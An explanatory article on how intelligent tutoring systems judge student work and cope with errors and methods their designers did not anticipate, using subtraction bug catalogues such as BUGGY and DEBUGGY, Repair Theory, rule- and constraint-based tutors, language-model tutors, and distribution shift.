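# How AI Tutors Handle Unanticipated Student Errors and Questions

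## How automated tutors work and what they fail to anticipate

An automated tutor is software that judges a student's work and responds with feedback, hints or new problems. Researchers began building such programs in the late 1960s, mostly for subjects with definite answers, such as arithmetic, algebra, physics and computer programming. For decades, tutors judged work using rules written by people or statistical programs fitted to examples. Since 2023, many new tutors have instead used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

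Designers have to prepare a tutor in advance by listing common student errors, collecting examples, or both. But students also make mistakes that nobody listed, solve problems by methods the designers never learned, or stop working and type that their parents are splitting up. How the software responds then depends largely on how it judges ordinary cases.

### The tutoring loop

*The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) described tutors as running two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop runs once for each task and chooses what the student should work on next. The inner loop runs once for each step, which is an on-screen action that advances the task, such as entering a line of algebra or typing a sentence in reply to a question. The tutor classifies the step and may respond with "right" or "wrong", an explanation of the error, or a hint. It also updates its estimate of what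 the student knows, which the outer loop can use to pick the next task. Simpler programs have no inner loop. They compare the student's final answer with the correct one, and perhaps with a few wrong ones whose cause the designers think they know.

Textbook accounts divide the same machinery into four parts. In *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Alkhatlan and Kalita (2018) describe them for beginners: a domain model holds the subject matter and checks the student's work, a student model holds an estimate of what the student knows, a tutor model determines when and how to step in, and an interface connects the other three to the student. Zerkouk, Mihoubi and Chikhaoui (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of AI-based Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, still treat this division as standard.

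VanLehn also distinguishes the step, which the computer can observe, from the "learning event", the unobservable thinking behind it. A tutor therefore judges both whether a piece of work is right (the verdict) and what thinking produced it (the diagnosis). The verdict can be right even when the diagnosis is badly wrong.

When a tutor misjudges an answer, the error also affects its estimate of what the student knows. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a widely used way of making that estimate, keeps a probability p that the student has mastered a given skill. It assumes a chance s that a student who has the skill slips, and a chance g that one who lacks it guesses correctly. After a right answer, the new estimate is p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g). After a wrong one, it is ps / (ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)). (The full method then adds a little for what the student may have learned from the attempt.) With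 illustrative values of p = 0.5, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, a right answer raises the estimate to 0.82 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.11. The formula treats the tutor's verdict as correct, so if the tutor rejects a correct solution because its method is unfamiliar, the estimate falls as far as it would after a real mistake, and the outer loop may assign more practice on something the student can already do.

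### One subtraction and its wrong answers

To solve 402 − 157 by the method taught in most American schools, a student has to borrow because 7 is larger than 2, but the tens column holds a zero. The student therefore borrows from the hundreds first, changing the 4 to 3 and the 0 to 10. Borrowing one of those tens leaves 9 in the tens column and turns the 2 in the units column into 12. Then 12 − 7 = 5, 9 − 5 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the answer is 245.

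Asked to subtract 157 from 402, one student takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column and gets 355. Another borrows from the hundreds column but forgets to reduce the ten in the tens column to nine, and gets 255. Both procedures appear in the long list of children's subtraction errors in the appendix to Brown and VanLehn's *Repair Theory* (1980). They use the word "bug" for a faulty variant of the correct procedure that is definite enough to predict the exact digits of a student's wrong answers. A slip is a mistake the student did not mean to make. Brown and VanLehn wanted a bug to reproduce a student's answers to an entire test before they attributed it to that student.

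That standard is demanding, and the example shows why they needed it. Their list also includes students who borrow ten whenever they need it but never reduce the column to the left, and they also get 355. Others, when the next column holds a zero, add ten to the units without taking it from anywhere, then borrow normally for the tens. They get 255. So neither wrong answer shows what the student was thinking, but a second problem can. On 62 − 44, the student who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger writes 22, while the one who never reduces the next column writes 28. On 402 − 107, the student who borrows from the hundreds to turn the zero into ten, but doesn't reduce that ten when borrowing for the units, ends up with a ten to write in a single column. The student who adds ten to the units without taking it from anywhere writes 305.

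In real use, tutors often receive little more than a student's numerical answer. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, the tutor of the online-learning nonprofit Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Nearly every student tried it, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions that contained a mistake. The messages were mostly bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat reported in *AI can help students learn new material, but many aren’t using it* that many students also went off topic or pressed for the answer.

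### Where the judgment comes from

Suppose a tutor's designers anticipated students who always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger, but not students who borrow from the tens column without reducing it by one.

A rule-based tutor checks students' work against rules or solution paths that people wrote. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, which VanLehn in 2006 called the most widely used tutor of its kind, runs its rules ahead of time to solve each problem in every acceptable way and stores the resulting steps. Some rules, called "buggy rules", are deliberately wrong. They generate common errors, and each has an explanation attached. A subtraction tutor built this way would match the answer 355 to a buggy rule and explain that one cannot swap the digits. If the student had instead borrowed without reducing the next column, that explanation would not address the error. The answer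 255 would match neither a correct step nor a buggy rule.

VanLehn lists three ways a tutor can respond to a step it cannot recognise: call it wrong, call it right, or tell the student that it does not recognise it. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor calls the step wrong, on the assumption that its rules cover every correct step. The student who wrote 255 would hear that the answer is incorrect and be invited to try again, which is true but not much help. How much this matters depends on what the tutor would have said otherwise. VanLehn gives the example of five common errors in multiplying out brackets. Teachers would respond to all five with the same reminder of the correct method, so a tutor gains nothing by telling them apart. I think most teachers would agree that the unreduced ten is different, because the student has already managed the harder part of the borrowing and needs only one correction.

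SQL-Tutor, which teaches the database language SQL, is based on the opposite assumption, that students will sometimes produce correct solutions nobody foresaw. It uses constraints instead of solution paths. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and another that must then hold, and the tutor objects only when the first is met and the second is not. For example, a subtraction constraint might require that when a student borrows through a zero, the zero becomes a nine. This would catch a child who left it as a ten, even if nobody had ever seen that error. But if no constraint applies to a wrong step, the tutor accepts it as correct.

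Other rule-based designs fall in between. Aleven, McLaren and colleagues describe tutors that compare a student's work with generalised examples of solutions, accept several strategies, and keep more than one interpretation open where necessary, as an answer like 355 requires. Andes, a physics tutor, sometimes takes VanLehn's third course. When a student wants help with an equation Andes cannot recognise, it asks what the student was trying to enter.

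A second kind of tutor uses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. People supply training data, which are examples labeled with the right category, and the program adjusts itself until it reproduces those labels reasonably well. AutoTutor, which discusses physics and other subjects in typed English, uses a related statistical technique. Its developers list the correct and incorrect ideas they expect in an answer. The program scores how close in meaning the student's sentence is to each idea, and counts an idea as present when its score passes a threshold.

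Recall and the false-alarm rate describe how well such a program detects a given error. Recall is the share of students with the error whom the program flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of students without the error whom it flags. If 20 students in a group of 100 always subtract the smaller digit from the larger and the program flags 18 of them, its recall is 90 percent. If it also flags 4 of the other 80, its false-alarm rate is 5 percent. Lowering the threshold for flagging a student usually catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms.

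A classifier whose only categories are "correct" and "smaller from larger" must assign 255 to one of them, and both are wrong. The program then either praises the student for a wrong answer or corrects a mistake he did not make. Designers can add a category for other errors, or have the program withhold a label when no score is high, but only if they think to do so. The two percentages don't reveal this problem, since they describe only the group on which they were measured. In a class where half the students leave the ten unreduced, false alarms could multiply without any change to the classifier.

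A language-model tutor generates its replies with a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Tutor makers often add little to the model. At launch, ChatGPT's study mode ran on instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers and other specialists. Khan Academy built Khanmigo on OpenAI's GPT-4 and restricted it from just giving answers, as Chalkbeat reported in *Sal Khan once said AI would revolutionize schools*. Some makers also supply information about the student. The British company Eedi gave its model a record of the topics each student had covered over the previous 20 weeks, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026).

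Such a tutor needs no entry for 255. A current model can do the subtraction, look for a procedure that leads to 255, and explain the unreduced ten to a student whose error its designers never considered. Older rule-based tutors could not do that. But the model may also present one of the two possible explanations as fact, and its basic design has no equivalent of VanLehn's "unrecognizable" category. Unless its instructions or training encourage it to ask, it gives a fluent reply by default. Its replies may also vary. In *Introducing study mode*, OpenAI accepted some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes across conversations so that it could revise the instructions quickly.

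These models now have more trouble managing a tutoring conversation than doing arithmetic. In *Are Agents Ready to Teach?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them on 354 teaching tasks. The models were generally capable when given organized evidence about a student and a single decision to make, but they fell short of professional standards when they had to tutor through a whole conversation and revise their view of the student after each reply.

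### What makes a situation unanticipated

An unanticipated situation is a student action or event that neither the tutor's designers nor its training data prepared it for. Whether a situation counts as unanticipated does not depend on how well the tutor responds. For example, a tutor that marks 255 wrong because it finds no match has correctly rejected an error it was not prepared for. A tutor can also fail on an error that its designers foresaw if they wrote the rule for it badly.

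New errors are the most familiar kind of input that tutors fail to anticipate. They keep appearing because students are, as Ben-Zeev puts it, inventive, and when they cannot solve a problem, they make up a procedure to get unstuck. For example, a child who has never learned to borrow from a zero still has to write something down, and may invent a way to do the subtraction.

The same inventiveness produces valid alternatives, which are correct steps that differ from the one the tutor expects. A student might add 3 to both numbers and write 405 − 160, which has the same answer and needs no borrowing through a zero. A tutor that checks for crossed-out digits could mistake this for a copying error. Whether it should accept the step is partly a decision about teaching. In VanLehn's usage, a step is "incorrect" only if the tutor ought to comment on it given its current aims, and a teacher who set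 the problem to give practice in borrowing may well want a comment. He recounts that instructors at two Air Force bases disagreed about which steps were correct in Sherlock, a tutor for repairing electronic equipment, because they valued time and spare parts differently.

A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning. The student who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column correctly gets 487 − 152 = 335, and will keep getting correct answers as long as no column needs borrowing. The knowledge-tracing formula allows for lucky guesses, but this student is not guessing. If the tutor treats subtraction as a single skill, two such problems raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.95, a common threshold for mastery, with the values used earlier. This kind of error is easy to miss because nothing on the screen looks unusual.

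Students sometimes ask about things other than the problem, such as who invented zero or whether the material will be on the test. They may also be dealing with something personal, which they may or may not mention. One of Chen and colleagues' tasks describes students who all scored 3 out of 10 in the same algebra session. Leo failed one problem five times and changed nothing after opening a hint. Tom, working above his usual level, used hints on his own and improved from 0 to 3 on the same items. A tutor that uses only scores cannot distinguish between them, but the intended response is to help Leo and let Tom continue on his own.

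Finally, a tutor may be unprepared for a method used by a whole group of students. In some schools, children learn to subtract by adding ten to a digit of the upper number and one to the next digit of the lower number. To find 402 − 157, they calculate 12 − 7 = 5, then 10 − 6 = 4, then 4 − 2 = 2. A tutor built around the borrowing method taught in American schools would occasionally encounter unexpected work from American students, but it would encounter it on every page from children taught this other method. This change in the mix of student work is an example of distribution shift.

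An error that is rare among students may not be new to a tutor. Brown and VanLehn list a bug in which the student copies the first digit from the upper number and the rest from the lower, so that 648 − 231 comes out as 631. Few teachers will ever see it, but a tutor with this bug in its library is prepared for it. Conversely, an error can be new to the software but common in one classroom because a recent lesson misled all the students in the same way.

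Novelty is also different from difficulty. A program can easily handle an eight-digit subtraction that a child would find hard, but a tutor designed around borrowing may fail to handle 405 − 160, even though it is easier than the original problem.

With a language-model tutor, a situation may be new to the people who wrote its instructions but covered in its training data, or the reverse. The instruction writers may never have heard of the unreduced ten, but the error has been in print since 1980, and the model may well have learned from text that describes it. When a school adopts its own notation, the training data contain nothing about it, but a designer who knows the school can write an instruction for it. Neither case is unanticipated under the definition. People outside the company that trained a model can rarely inspect its training data, so they often cannot tell whether the data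 covered a given error.

### Hard cases

Designers can anticipate a student's input without listing it in advance. In Andes, a student may combine basic physics equations into new ones, and VanLehn estimates that N basic equations allow on the order of 2^N combinations, or about a thousand for ten equations. Nobody could store them all for every problem, so Andes checks equations by a different method. This method covers correct combinations that no designer wrote down, so they still count as anticipated. Designers also expect slips in general, so if a student means 245 and types 254, the tutor can suitably respond by asking the student to check the answer, even though nobody foresaw that particular slip.

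Known errors, or bugs, are harder to identify when a student combines two of them. Suppose a student borrows without reducing the next column and also writes 0 whenever the upper digit is zero and the lower one is not. On 402 − 157, the first bug alone gives 355. The second alone gives the correct answer, 245, because proper borrowing has already turned the zero into a nine. Together they give 305. A tutor that tests one bug at a time would not anticipate this answer, while a tutor that tests combinations from the same list would. Brown and VanLehn describe their diagnostic programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, as explaining a student's errors by combining basic bugs from a fixed set.

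Language models have the same difficulty with a listed error in unfamiliar wording. In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) turned 101 documented misconceptions into small programs that make the corresponding mistakes. One program borrows without reducing the next column, both in bare sums and in a word problem about a shop that had 561 items and sold 526, where it answers 45 instead of 35. They showed language models one wrong answer and asked what the same student would write on a differently presented problem. Nine models, of modest size by 2026 standards, solved 66 percent of the problems correctly but predicted the student's mistake only 40 percent of the time.

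That gap partly reflects the difference between two tasks, predicting an error and solving a problem. In a cleaner comparison, where only the form of the new problem changed, accuracy fell by 10 to 21 points. Three of the larger models averaged 49 percent when they had to work out the misconception from an example and 48 percent when they received a plain English description of it. They had difficulty following a wrong procedure faithfully even when told what it was. Including the student's working along with the answer raised accuracy by 3 to 15 points.

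## Catalogues of known errors and the errors they miss

An error catalogue is a list of known bugs or misconceptions against which a tutor matches a student's work. The best documented one covers whole-number subtraction. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton started it in the 1970s at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts, and by the early 1980s they and their colleagues had checked thousands of children's tests against it. Few subjects suit the approach better, because subtraction is a short procedure, every answer is right or wrong, and American schools teach it in roughly the same sequence. If nobody could complete the list for subtraction, a complete list for physics or programming would be unlikely.

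### Matching a whole test against a list

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who followed a consistent but wrong rule for addition. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. He added 923 and 481 and got 114, because 2 + 8 = 10 and 9 + 4 = 13 each put a 1 in the answer. His teacher thought for much of a school year that he did arithmetic at random. When a word problem required him to add 2,975 miles and 1,828 miles, he answered 3191, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, decided that he had trouble with word problems as well. The researchers admit that they also took him for erratic until they found the rule. Cataloguing bugs is useful because a bug that nobody has described looks like carelessness.

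The program BUGGY starts from a model of the correct procedure, split into small parts such as finding the difference between two digits or taking one from the next column. Its developers wrote faulty versions of each part, based on errors they had seen. Replacing a correct part with a faulty version gives a complete procedure that a computer can run to produce specific wrong answers.

*Error Patterns* (Orey, 1987) summarises how the program diagnoses a student's errors. The program works out the answers that each faulty procedure would give on the test and compares them with the student's. If one procedure's answers match on every problem, the program attributes that bug to the student. Otherwise it counts the matches and grades the student as consistent, fairly consistent or inconsistent. Orey reports that the library held 110 single bugs and 20 compound ones, which the researchers had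 drawn from 1,325 students' answers to a 15-item test.

Burton's later program, DEBUGGY, also searches for new combinations of bugs. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) shows a test on which a student answered 3005 − 28 with 1087 and 34 − 14 with 24. One bug in the database makes a student skip over zeros when borrowing. In 3005 − 28, such a student borrows from the 3 for the units column, getting 15 − 8 = 7, and borrows from the same digit again for the tens column, getting 10 − 2 = 8, which leaves 1087. But this bug alone would give the correct answer, 20, for 34 − 14. To get 24, the student must also have a second bug, copying the digit down whenever the two digits in a column are equal. Together the two bugs reproduce both answers. The search is difficult because one bug can change the digits on which another operates, so the program cannot simply add up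 their separate effects.

DEBUGGY cannot identify a bug that is missing from its database, so the team used it to filter out the students whose work it could explain. Three people then looked for patterns in the remaining students' work and added any new bugs they found to the database. Some developers now search tutors' logs for new misconceptions in a similar way.

### How many students the programs could diagnose

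In 1980, Brown and VanLehn reported that their database was converging. It accounted for a substantial number of student errors, and new tests were turning up few new bugs. In *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, Orey and Burton (1992) wrote that programs of this kind had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. (This is John Burton, not the Burton who wrote DEBUGGY.) Both statements can be true, because a list of bugs can stop growing while many children still match nothing on it.

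Of the 1,013 children in VanLehn's main study, DEBUGGY found 98 with no errors, 198 whose errors it attributed only to slips, and 340 with one or more bugs. It could not analyse the other 377, or 37 percent. If the children with no errors or only slips are left out, the program failed on 377 of 717, or 53 percent. Orey and Burton's "half" may come from a similar count.

VanLehn's main explanation for these failures is that the children made too many slips. Most of the failures did not come from missing bugs. A child who has a listed bug but also occasionally writes 7 − 3 = 5 no longer matches the bug's predictions, and a 20-item test provides little evidence of which answers were slips.

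In a smaller study, human analysts with more evidence did much better than DEBUGGY. Children took two tests on consecutive days, and each problem on one had a close counterpart on the other, so the analysts could spot a slip by comparing a child's answers to the two. DEBUGGY could not analyse 44 of the 134 papers, while the human analysts could not analyse 11. They attributed 61 papers to slips alone, compared with the program's 41, and found 14 in which the child switched between bugs partway through. VanLehn still preferred the program's verdicts as his official data because his own hopes about which bugs would turn up could bias his analysis.

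The same study measured how long bugs last. Sixty-seven children took both tests, with no teaching in between. Only three had the same bugs on both days. Twelve got stuck at the same points each day but found different ways around them, and another 13 had a difficulty on one day but not on the other. Most of the rest knew the correct procedure and made only slips. Stable bugs, the kind of error the catalogue lists, were therefore rare in this group. The children were third graders late in the school year, and VanLehn reports that bugs are more common earlier, before the lessons have covered the whole procedure.

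Orey suggests that some of this instability arises because children learn while they work. A child who improves halfway through a test has followed two procedures, and a program designed to find only one will classify the answers as inconsistent. It is unclear how often this happens, but Orey cites a study by Richard Young and Tim O'Shea in which only 2 of 51 test papers showed a change of procedure.

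### Generating errors instead of listing them

A list of bugs doesn't explain why children make these errors and not others. In *Towards a Generative Theory of Bugs*, Brown and VanLehn call their catalogue deliberately ad hoc, because they had described the bugs in the most open-ended notation they could find. With Repair Theory, they tried to derive the bugs from a few principles, and so predict errors nobody had yet seen.

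The theory takes the correct procedure, written as a set of rules, and deletes one. The deletion stands for a step the student never learned or has forgotten. Following the remaining rules often leads to an impasse, a point where the next action is impossible. A typical computer program would stop there, but a student taking a test improvises. The theory has a short list of these improvisations, called repairs, which include skipping the action, giving up on the problem and swapping the two digits. Other rules, called critics, exclude repairs that would make the work look wrong on the page. One critic excludes a blank in the middle of an answer, and another excludes two digits in one column.

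In the earlier example of 402 − 157, deleting the rule to borrow when the upper digit is too small leaves the student stuck in the units column, because the remaining rules do not allow taking 7 from 2. The student could skip every such column, but a critic rejects that repair because it would leave gaps in the answer. If the student gives up instead, they stop at the first column that needs borrowing. If they swap the digits, they get 7 − 2 = 5, 5 − 0 = 5 and 4 − 1 = 3. The answer, 355, matches that of a student who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. Another repair falls back on counting objects. Someone who has two apples and loses seven has none left, so the student writes 0 in the units and tens columns and gets 300. This one missing rule leads to three bugs that the researchers had observed in children.

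The critic that removed an absurd procedure elsewhere in the theory also removed a genuine bug, since some children leave blanks in columns that need borrowing.

A critic can also create an impasse. On 504 − 108, a student who borrows across the zero without reducing the 10 to 9 gets 10 − 0 = 10 in the tens column, where only one digit fits. Writing both digits anyway gives 3106, while carrying the 1 to the hundreds column, as in addition, gives 406. The researchers had seen both bugs.

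The theory generated 33 procedures. Sixteen of them were known bugs when Brown and VanLehn first tested it in September 1979, and that number had risen to 21 by December, so the theory had predicted some errors before anyone found them. But the catalogue then contained 89 observed bugs, and the theory missed 68 of them.

Adding more repairs would close that gap but could also predict nonsensical errors, because each new repair applies at every impasse. For example, some children answer 7654 − 31 with 4323 because, when they run out of digits in the lower number, they look to the right and use the 3 again. Adding this repair to the theory explains the bug, but it also predicts that a child who cannot take one from a zero will take it from the column that needed the ten, an error nobody had observed. A theory that generated every possible procedure would include every real bug but be useless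 for diagnosis.

VanLehn later replaced the deletions with a simulated learner, a program called Sierra, that works through textbook lessons. In *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, VanLehn (1987) uses this approach to explain a bug in which students always reduce the leftmost column when they borrow. The textbooks in his sample introduced borrowing with only two-digit numbers, where the column to the left is also the leftmost one. On 365 − 109 these are different columns, and a student who has learned both descriptions of the column to reduce gets stuck. Reducing the leftmost column gives 166, reducing the column to the left of the units gives the correct answer, 256, and reducing neither gives 266. One child used all three methods on a single test. This accounts for some of the changes from day to day, since a child with the same gap in knowledge can work around it in different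 ways.

Sierra also revealed gaps in the catalogue. At the end of the main study the database held 103 bugs, and VanLehn and two other analysts were confident that few remained undiscovered in the children's papers. VanLehn called this confidence "misplaced" after Sierra generated bugs they had not thought of and six of those appeared in the papers.

*Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman et al., 2018) describes a more recent system that needs no list of bugs. It starts with the basic skills of arithmetic and infers from a student's answers how the student has wrongly combined them. On data from about 300 students, the system reproduced 86 percent of the answers that contained clearly systematic mistakes. That figure excludes the kind of erratic work that defeated DEBUGGY, so it is not the share of struggling students the system can diagnose. As with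 DEBUGGY, several faulty procedures can fit the same few answers. But the system can describe bugs that nobody has catalogued.

### Judging steps and intentions

All these programs worked mainly from final answers. A computer program written by a student contains much more information than an answer does, because it sets out a whole solution step by step. Orey gives this as the advantage of PROUST, which W. Lewis Johnson built to find errors in beginners' Pascal programs.

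A program's code alone is not enough to determine what is wrong with it. Johnson and Draper (1982), in *Classifying Bugs is a Tricky Business*, argue that anyone classifying a bug has to consider the plan the programmer had in mind. Suppose an assignment asks for the average of a series of typed numbers, with 99999 marking the end. A student's program reads one number and then averages every whole number from there up to 99999. The program correctly solves a different problem. Only someone who knows the assignment could tell that the student may have meant to read the next typed number but wrote an instruction that adds one instead.

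PROUST therefore begins with a description of what the assignment requires, such as reading the input and keeping a running total. It has a library of common ways to program each of these goals. It guesses which one the student intended, compares that plan with the code, and uses a stock of known errors to explain any differences. If several guesses are possible, it looks for the one that best explains the whole program. When it can explain only part of a program, it can give a partial analysis or none. PROUST can thus recognise many programs its designers never saw, but it still depends on lists of correct plans as well as errors. If a student solves the problem with an original plan, PROUST may find no match in its library.

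Tutors that respond while a student works have to judge every step. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor does this by comparing each step with those that its correct and buggy rules can produce, a method called model tracing. According to Aleven (2010), designers who use this method need a precise account of the knowledge behind students' performance, including their strategies and how they apply general principles to particular problems.

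Because the tutor marks every unmatched step wrong, it rejects unlisted correct methods as well as unlisted errors. Rejecting a correct method is called over-rejection. For example, a tutor with rules only for borrowing would reject 405 − 160. Designers can reduce over-rejection by adding rules for more strategies, but each addition takes work. Aleven acknowledges that fidelity to students' thinking and ease of engineering sometimes conflict, though he judges that the Geometry Cognitive Tutor's model did reasonably well on both.

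Constraint-based tutors, such as Antonija Mitrovic's SQL-Tutor, run the opposite risk. Each constraint expresses a principle that correct solutions have to respect. The approach comes from Stellan Ohlsson, who had earlier written, with Pat Langley, one of the subtraction programs that Orey and Burton criticise. Ohlsson (2016) traces it to attempts in the 1980s to clarify what it means to perform a skill with understanding instead of by rote. His typical case of rote learning was schoolchildren who make nonsensical errors in mathematics.

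For example, a constraint might require that when a student adds ten to a column, the next column to the left goes down by one. On 365 − 109, this catches both the student who reduced the leftmost column and got 166 and the student who reduced nothing and got 266. The tutor can remind both students of the principle, but it cannot tell from the violation alone that the first student has the right idea about borrowing and is applying it in the wrong place. If no constraint covered the mistake, the tutor would accept both wrong answers, an error called over-validation.

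### Would a complete catalogue be enough?

The case for collecting more errors depends on several claims that researchers seldom set out together:

1. Students of a given topic make a limited number of systematic errors, so with enough data a catalogue can include them all.
2. If an error is in the catalogue, a tutor can recognise it in a student's work.
3. Recognising the error reveals what the student has misunderstood.
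4. A tutor that knows what the student has misunderstood teaches better than one that knows only that the answer is wrong.

If all of these are true, unanticipated errors are a temporary problem, and the remedy is more data.

The claim that the list of subtraction bugs is finite in practice has fair support. New bugs became hard to find, and Sierra added only six to the 103 already in the database. The missing bugs also tend to be rare. In VanLehn's data, one common bug involving zeros appeared 64 times, while another, in which the child borrows from the lower number when the upper digit is zero, appeared once. A catalogue could lack many rare bugs and still cover nearly every child who has a stable bug. Even so, Brown and VanLehn did not assume that their database was complete, partly because they had learned the most from the rare bugs.

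But the list is complete, at best, for particular students taught in a particular way. If two-digit examples cause children to reduce the leftmost column, a publisher who adds three-digit examples should make that bug rarer, but may introduce another. Derek Sleeman developed the Leeds Modelling System to diagnose errors in school algebra, and its rules covered most of the difficulties of the 15-year-olds for whom he had compiled them. But when he used it with 24 pupils aged 14, interviews revealed misunderstandings that it had not detected, including some about what algebraic notation means. New topics also need new lists. VanLehn cites studies that found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

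Recognising a listed error is a separate problem, and a longer list can make it harder. A catalogue of 110 single bugs yields 5,995 pairs and more than 215,000 sets of three. Not all of these combinations are possible, but a program that searches them will find more accidental matches and need more answers to rule them out. The difficulty is greater for a tutor that has to respond after one answer. Even a complete catalogue would not show which of two listed bugs led a child to answer 355, and a second problem would not settle it either if the child slipped or changed method.

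VanLehn himself stresses that bugs are "only a notation for systematic errors and not an explanation". In his thesis, Orey gave five eight-year-olds a subtraction test and then interviewed them about their understanding. He found no clear connection between their error patterns and the understanding they showed in the interviews, and concluded that a good diagnostic program should use both. Five children are too few to settle much, but Orey and Burton went further in 1992, concluding that error patterns were unrelated to the richer clinical diagnosis and that the clinical approach seemed more appropriate. If so, two children who write the same wrong answers may need different help.

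Catalogues can reasonably be defended as one tool among several, since teachers also work from an incomplete knowledge of errors and a partial diagnosis is arguably better than none. DEBUGGY also rightly left 377 children without a label when it could not explain their work, instead of choosing the nearest bug. But even a complete list of errors would not prepare a tutor for everything, because some unanticipated situations are not errors. A list of wrong procedures has no entry for 405 − 160, or for a question about whether the material will be on the test.

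### Whether diagnosis improves teaching

In 1989, Sleeman and colleagues tested whether high-school algebra students learn more when tutoring addresses their particular errors. Some students received this help, while others saw the correct procedure again with no discussion of what they had done wrong. Both kinds of tutoring worked better than none, but the error-specific help had no clear advantage over reteaching.

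This result was awkward for a field that had worked on diagnosis for years. Repair Theory offers a possible explanation. If a bug is a temporary way around a missing step, correcting the bug doesn't teach the step, and the student may get around it differently the next day. Reteaching the whole procedure at least includes the missing step. The result also fits VanLehn's example of five errors in multiplying out brackets that call for the same reminder.

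Nicolson (1992), however, compared a tutor with and without diagnosis in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* and argued that diagnosis can be worthwhile. The benefit probably depends on whether the diagnosis is correct and whether it changes what the tutor does next. For example, a student who borrows from the leftmost column instead of the adjacent one needs one short correction, while a student who has never learned to borrow needs the lesson.

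If reteaching often works about as well as addressing the specific error, a gap in the list of errors may do a student fairly little harm, provided the tutor can still tell correct work from incorrect work. A gap in the tutor's knowledge of correct methods is more serious, because the tutor then reteaches a student who has made no mistake.

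## Distribution shift and brittleness

Unlike a tutor built on an error catalogue, a tutor that learned from examples has no list that people can check for gaps. The work it can judge depends on its training distribution, which is the mix of student work and correct labels it learned from. Whether it is ready for a particular class depends on how the class differs from those examples.

### Three ways a class can differ from the training data

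A tutor sees student work x and should give it a label y, such as "correct" or the name of a bug. The training examples follow a probability distribution P(x, y), which gives the chance of each combination of work and label. The work of the students who use the tutor, paired with the labels it should get, follows another distribution, Q(x, y). Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. *Shift Happens* (2021) also defines it this way.

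The joint probability P(x, y) of a piece of work x and a label y equals P(x), the chance that the work turns up, times P(y | x), the chance that it deserves that label. It also equals P(y) times P(x | y). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that older theory often assumed each input has exactly one correct label. That assumption is too simple, because two different bugs produce the answer 355 to 402 − 157.

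In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not. For example, some children subtract by adding the same amount to both numbers instead of borrowing. Their written work looks different from the work in a training set from American schools, but their correct solutions should still be labeled correct.

In label shift, some labels become more or less common, while the work that goes with each label looks the same as before. Suppose that in the training examples, 80 percent of the children who wrote 355 always took the smaller digit from the larger, and 20 percent borrowed without reducing the next column. The tutor learns to diagnose the more common bug. In a class that has just started borrowing, the proportions might be reversed. Each bug still produces the same written work, but the tutor's diagnosis is now wrong four times out of five. If someone can estimate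 the new proportions, they can easily correct the diagnosis by multiplying the old probability of each bug by Q(y)/P(y) and rescaling the results to add up to one. Here 0.8 × (0.2/0.8) = 0.2 and 0.2 × (0.8/0.2) = 0.8.

Concept shift means that the same work deserves a different label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a news story that is local or world news depending on where the newspaper is. In a classroom, the people who labelled the training examples may have accepted 405 − 160 as a way of solving 402 − 157, while a teacher who set the problem to practise borrowing wants the tutor to comment on it. Only the teacher can reveal this shift, because the students' pages may look exactly like the training examples.

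Naming a distribution shift is easier than confirming that nothing else has changed. On 402 − 157, a child who subtracts by equal additions but forgets to add the ones to the lower number calculates 12 − 7 = 5, 10 − 5 = 5 and 4 − 1 = 3, and gets 355. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets the same answer. For a tutor that sees only final answers, what looks like a change in inputs therefore also changes which mistake 355 indicates.

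### Why a low error rate in training promises little

Let R_P(f) be the error rate of a tutor f on the training distribution P, and R_Q(f) its error rate on the distribution Q it encounters in use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the relation R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ, where Δ is the error added by moving from P to Q. Developers usually test the tutor on examples held back from training. This detects a tutor that has only memorised its training examples, but it does not measure Δ because the held-back examples also come from P.

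Suppose two programs learn to grade subtraction from problems that never need borrowing. One learns to accept correct answers, and the other learns to accept the answers of a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger. Without borrowing, these answers are the same, so both programs have an error rate of zero, and no amount of testing on such problems can tell them apart. Both programs then grade a class where every problem needs borrowing, 40 percent of the answers are correct, 20 percent come from the smaller-from-larger bug, and the rest are other mistakes. Both reject the other mistakes, but the program that learned the bug also rejects the correct answers and accepts the buggy ones, so it is wrong on 60 percent of the answers.

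A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, explained in the book, limits the tutor's error on new work when there are only two possible verdicts: R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½d + λ. The term ½d is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules the tutor might have learned, between how often the two rules disagree on the training work and how often they disagree on the new work. In the example, the two programs never disagree in training but disagree on 60 percent of the new class's answers, so ½d is at least 0.6 and the whole failure falls within the theorem's limit. The term λ is large when no single rule could do well in both settings. For example, if two teachers want opposite verdicts on work like 405 − 160, and their students often produce it, a tutor that applies the same rule to both classes cannot satisfy both teachers. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled student work, but they need labels from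 the new class to estimate λ.

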